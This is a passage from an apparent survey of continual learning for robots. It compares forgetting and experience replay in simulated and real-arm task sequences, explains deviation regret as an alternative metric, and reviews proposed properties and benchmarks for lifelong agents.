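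Such tests are practical in simulation. The standard matrix for one suite takes 2,750 trials. LIBERO-Plus has 2,402 altered scenes for LIBERO-Spatial, so a full matrix using them all would take roughly 13,000 trials. Testing each task only twice, right after its own stage and at the end of the sequence, would take fewer than 5,000 and still show the loss.

### Sequences on real robots

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons to distrust simulated results. They consider LIBERO's tasks too similar to one another, suspect that pretraining data overlap with the benchmarks, and object that earlier studies used information from the future.

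The last point concerns action normalisation. A policy usually outputs numbers on a standard scale, and software converts them into movements. If the first task needs movements of up to 5 centimetres and the second up to 10, an output of 1.0 means 5 centimetres on the first task's scale and 10 on the second's. According to Zhu and colleagues, the simulated studies calculated one scale from all the tasks before training began, which a robot can't do if it doesn't know its future tasks. In their own comparison, keeping the first task's scale throughout worked better than giving each task its own, but this requires a first task with a wide enough range of movement.

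They used two six-jointed arms and four cameras, and collected 4,000 demonstrations for ten tasks. Besides giving partial credit for completed steps, they deduct points for mistakes, such as half a point for knocking over a can. These are the final scores for the two-armed sequence, again out of 100:

| Task, in training order | Steps | Single-task baseline | Sequential fine-tuning | Experience replay |
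|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put bread in a pot and the pot on a towel | 6 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Put two cola cans in a box | 4 | 90.0 | 5.0 | 97.5 |
| Put three fruits in a basket in order | 6 | 96.7 | 43.3 | 100.0 |
| Fold a T-shirt | 5 | 76.7 | 50.0 | 96.7 |
| Put a bag in a box and close the lids | 6 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 96.7 |

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with sequential fine-tuning, real robot arms lost about 82% of their initial score on earlier one-armed tasks and 74% on earlier two-armed tasks. In the replay study, the corresponding losses in simulation were between 76% and 89% on LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-10. These figures don't support Zhu and colleagues' claim that forgetting was more severe than in earlier simulations. The comparison is rough, because partial credit makes the real losses look smaller and the replay study averages over all later stages.

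Small replay stores also seem to have a similar effect. The real one-armed policy lost an average of nine points with one stored demonstration per old task. In the replay study, π0 lost about 12 points with 100 samples per task, or roughly one demonstration. The real policy's average loss disappeared with two to ten stored demonstrations per task, depending on the stage.

The share of training steps that replayed old demonstrations mattered more. With replay in 5% of steps, scores on old tasks fell by an average of 21 points, while with 20% they rose by 1.5. At 50% they rose by 8.7 points, but the policy learned each task less well when it was new, so some of that improvement may have been delayed learning.

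In the last experiment, the robot learned all ten tasks, alternating between one arm and two. The 20% replay setting that had worked before caused severe forgetting of two-armed tasks. Zhu and colleagues raised replay to 30% and drew two-armed demonstrations twice as often as one-armed ones, and the average loss fell to 2.7 points. They chose this setting after seeing the first one fail, but a robot at work couldn't go back and start again. The study used a single random seed and doesn't state how many trials each score is based on. It doesn't report any systematic change of camera, lighting or layout, so it doesn't conflict with the result from Ruiz and colleagues.

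Replay worked less well when Du and colleagues taught a two-armed robot to fold a sweater to the left, to the right and upwards. It improved retention, but the robot still forgot severely after the third task. All three tasks start with the same sweater but require different movements, while most of Zhu and colleagues' tasks involve different objects. Conflict between tasks may therefore matter more than whether the robot is real or simulated.

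In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026), a robot makes sandwiches with different ingredients in four steps. In one example of sequential fine-tuning, the robot still grasped the bread three tasks later but released it off the plate, and after four tasks it completed none of the steps. With replay, the robot kept the overall movement but lost some precision, so a fried egg slipped from its hand or the cheese slid off the bread.

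*World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (2026) uses three closely related real tasks in which the robot puts a carrot in a bowl, a carrot on a plate, and an eggplant in a bowl. *CIDER* (2026) covers six tasks that a robot learned by reinforcement learning, runs 100 trials per task, and compares the results with single-task experts. Testing every task learned so far after each stage, with 100 trials per task, would take 2,100 trials, or 105 hours if each trial lasts three minutes.

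### What the usual protocol leaves out

Ten tasks are few for a household robot. Zhu and colleagues' replay store holds 100 single-arm demonstrations regardless of the number of tasks, so after 100 tasks it would hold only one per task. With one demonstration per task, there was already some forgetting in a sequence of five tasks.

The tasks also change only when the experimenter decides, and somebody resets the scene before each trial, so the policy never has to recover from mistakes it made in earlier trials. In a real kitchen, if the robot knocks a cup behind the toaster, the cup is still there when it starts the next task.

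The goals stay fixed as well. If the owner moves the plates to another cupboard, the robot should stop going to the old one. A results matrix can't reward this, because every drop on an old task counts as a loss.

### Bowling and Elelimy's alternative

Some researchers think that these gaps call for a different kind of measurement. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that four habits of the field conflict with this idea:

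- Researchers model the environment as a Markov decision process, usually with the added assumption that an agent can return to earlier situations.
- They treat a finished product, such as an optimal policy, as the goal of learning.
- They score agents by expected total reward.
- They test in episodes that start afresh each time.

An agent can stop learning once it finds a fixed optimal policy, if one exists. Continual learning is needed when the world keeps changing, or when it is too large for the agent to represent and so seems to change even if it is stable. Expected reward is an average over repeated attempts from a similar starting point, which an agent doesn't get in a single real life. Average reward over one long life isn't a safe substitute, because an agent may do well only by happening to end up somewhere easy.

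Their alternative compares the agent with a changed version of itself, in the situations that it actually reached. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) develop the idea in a longer paper with the same title. The calculation has four steps:

1. Treat each moment of the agent's life as the start of a new world, with everything that has happened so far as given.
2. Choose a deviation, which is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as always using the version saved last Monday.
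3. For each moment, take the reward expected over the next H steps with the deviation and subtract the reward expected without it. Rewards later in the window count for less.
4. Average the differences over all T moments.

The result is the deviation regret:

ρ = (1/T) × the sum, over all moments t, of (expected reward with the deviation − expected reward without it).

Suppose a robot's expected rewards at four moments are 5, 5, 3 and 1, and last Monday's version would have earned 4, 5, 5 and 5 in the same situations. The differences are −1, 0, 2 and 4, and their average, 1.25, is the regret. The robot would have done better on average if it had kept the old version. An agent that adapts well should bring the regret towards zero or below for every deviation in a chosen set.

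The agent never lived through the alternative, so its reward has to come from an estimate. Elelimy and colleagues use importance sampling, which gives more weight to stretches of experience in which the changed policy would have been likelier to choose the same actions. If the agent chose each of three actions with probability 0.5 and the changed policy would have chosen them with probability 0.8, that stretch gets a weight of (0.8/0.5)³ = 4.1. The estimate approaches the true value as experience grows, provided that the agent always gives every action some minimum probability. (The printed algorithm subtracts in the opposite order from the definition, which reverses the sign.)

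This would be difficult on a robot arm. With a minimum probability of 0.05 and a window of only ten steps, a single weight could be as large as 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, so the estimate could need an impractical amount of experience to stabilize. The proof also assumes a finite set of actions, while an arm's actions are continuous. A more practical version might run saved policies on the robot for short periods and compare their rewards with the current policy's.

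The researchers tested the idea on a simulated swimming robot that never resets. They trained ten agents for 50 million steps each with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All ten learned at first but had failed by about 20 million steps. The researchers then compared the agents with earlier saved versions of themselves. Once an agent was failing, its best saved version would almost always have earned more reward than the current one. A drop in average reward would also have revealed the failure, but the regret shows that the agent had already had a better policy.

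Deviation regret doesn't rank agents, a serious limitation that both papers acknowledge. Suppose an agent's first move leads either to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock, or to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. Expected reward would favour whichever agent happened to choose the easy game. Deviation regret avoids this by judging each agent in the game it reached, but this also means that the scores of agents that chose different games aren't comparable. Bowling and Elelimy accept that leaderboards may still need expected reward.

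### Ten properties of a lifelong agent

In an October 2026 paper, Meinert and colleagues list ten desirable properties of an agent rather than starting from its score. They call the list "opinionated" and don't intend it as a test that every agent must pass.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Task-free, non-episodic online learning | Learning during one uninterrupted life, without task labels, boundaries or resets |
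| 2. Stability and plasticity | Keeping useful abilities while staying able to learn, revise and relearn |
| 3. Bounded adaptive capacity | Working within fixed limits on storage, model size and computation |
| 4. Adaptive hierarchical computation | Using little computation for simple problems and more for complex ones |
| 5. Active sensing | Choosing what to observe and how closely |
| 6. Persistent memory and long-range credit | Recalling old information when it matters, and linking late consequences to earlier actions |
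| 7. Reward-independent learning and transfer | Learning things before any reward makes them useful, and using them later |
| 8. Predictive world modelling | Predicting what actions will lead to, and how uncertain the prediction is |
| 9. Outcome trade-offs | Weighing delays, risks and competing objectives |
| 10. Concurrent hierarchical planning | Building plans from reusable parts and coordinating several at once |

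They know of no published evaluation that shows all ten properties in one agent. In their coverage table, they rate benchmarks on the three conditions in property 1 and on the six mainly behavioural properties, 2 and 6 to 10. The table leaves out properties 3 to 5, which require evidence about the agent's internal workings or use of resources. The selection below shows which behavioural properties each benchmark tests at least in part.

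| Benchmark | Without labels or boundaries | Without resets | Behavioural properties tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual World | No | No | 2, 7 |
| COOM | No | No | 2, 7 |
| CORA | Only some methods | No | 2, 7 |
| EARL | Yes | Resets are rare | None |
| Lifelong Hopper and Ant | Yes | Yes | 2, 7, 8, 10 |
| Jelly Bean World, one experiment | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Forager | Yes | Yes | 2, 6 |

EARL tests how well agents learn when resets are rare. Hopper and Ant are simulated walking robots whose target speed changes while they keep moving. The last two benchmarks are grid worlds. These environments are far simpler than a kitchen, so fewer resets don't necessarily make a test more realistic. The coverage table doesn't include LIBERO. Its standard protocol would do poorly on property 1 because it resets the scene and trains on demonstrations collected in advance.

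Meinert and colleagues also propose their own test, a grid world where an agent must find food and water. Salty beans relieve hunger at once but cause thirst later, so the agent benefits from carrying a water bean in advance. The colours of the beans change from region to region, and eaten beans don't grow back. People can already play the game, but the researchers haven't calibrated it or compared agents on it. The game also has no arm or physical objects, so success would show little about handling a real cup.

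### The case for controlled sequences

Meinert and colleagues want to keep fixed task sequences because they allow controlled, reproducible measurements of forgetting and transfer. They warn that scores from richer worlds are hard to interpret. In AgarCL, a continuing game with opponents and a limited view, an agent might fail because it forgot something, explored too little or couldn't see enough. The total score doesn't show which of these caused a failure or which ability produced a high score.

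Short, controlled sequences are also worth keeping because they take less robot time. If one uninterrupted run lasts a month, comparing two methods over five runs each takes ten robot-months. With a controlled sequence, experimenters can also retest a saved policy as often as they like. Ruiz and colleagues found the hidden forgetting by testing the same saved policies on the same tasks and changing only the scene.

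Results from controlled task sequences may depend on the controlled conditions. Experimenters can check this by relaxing one condition at a time. For example, they could run the same five tasks with and without resets, keeping the starting policy, training time and task order the same. If replay beats sequential fine-tuning in both versions, its advantage doesn't depend on resets. If it wins only with resets, experimenters should next find out whether the robot forgot its skills or got stuck in a situation it had never practised.
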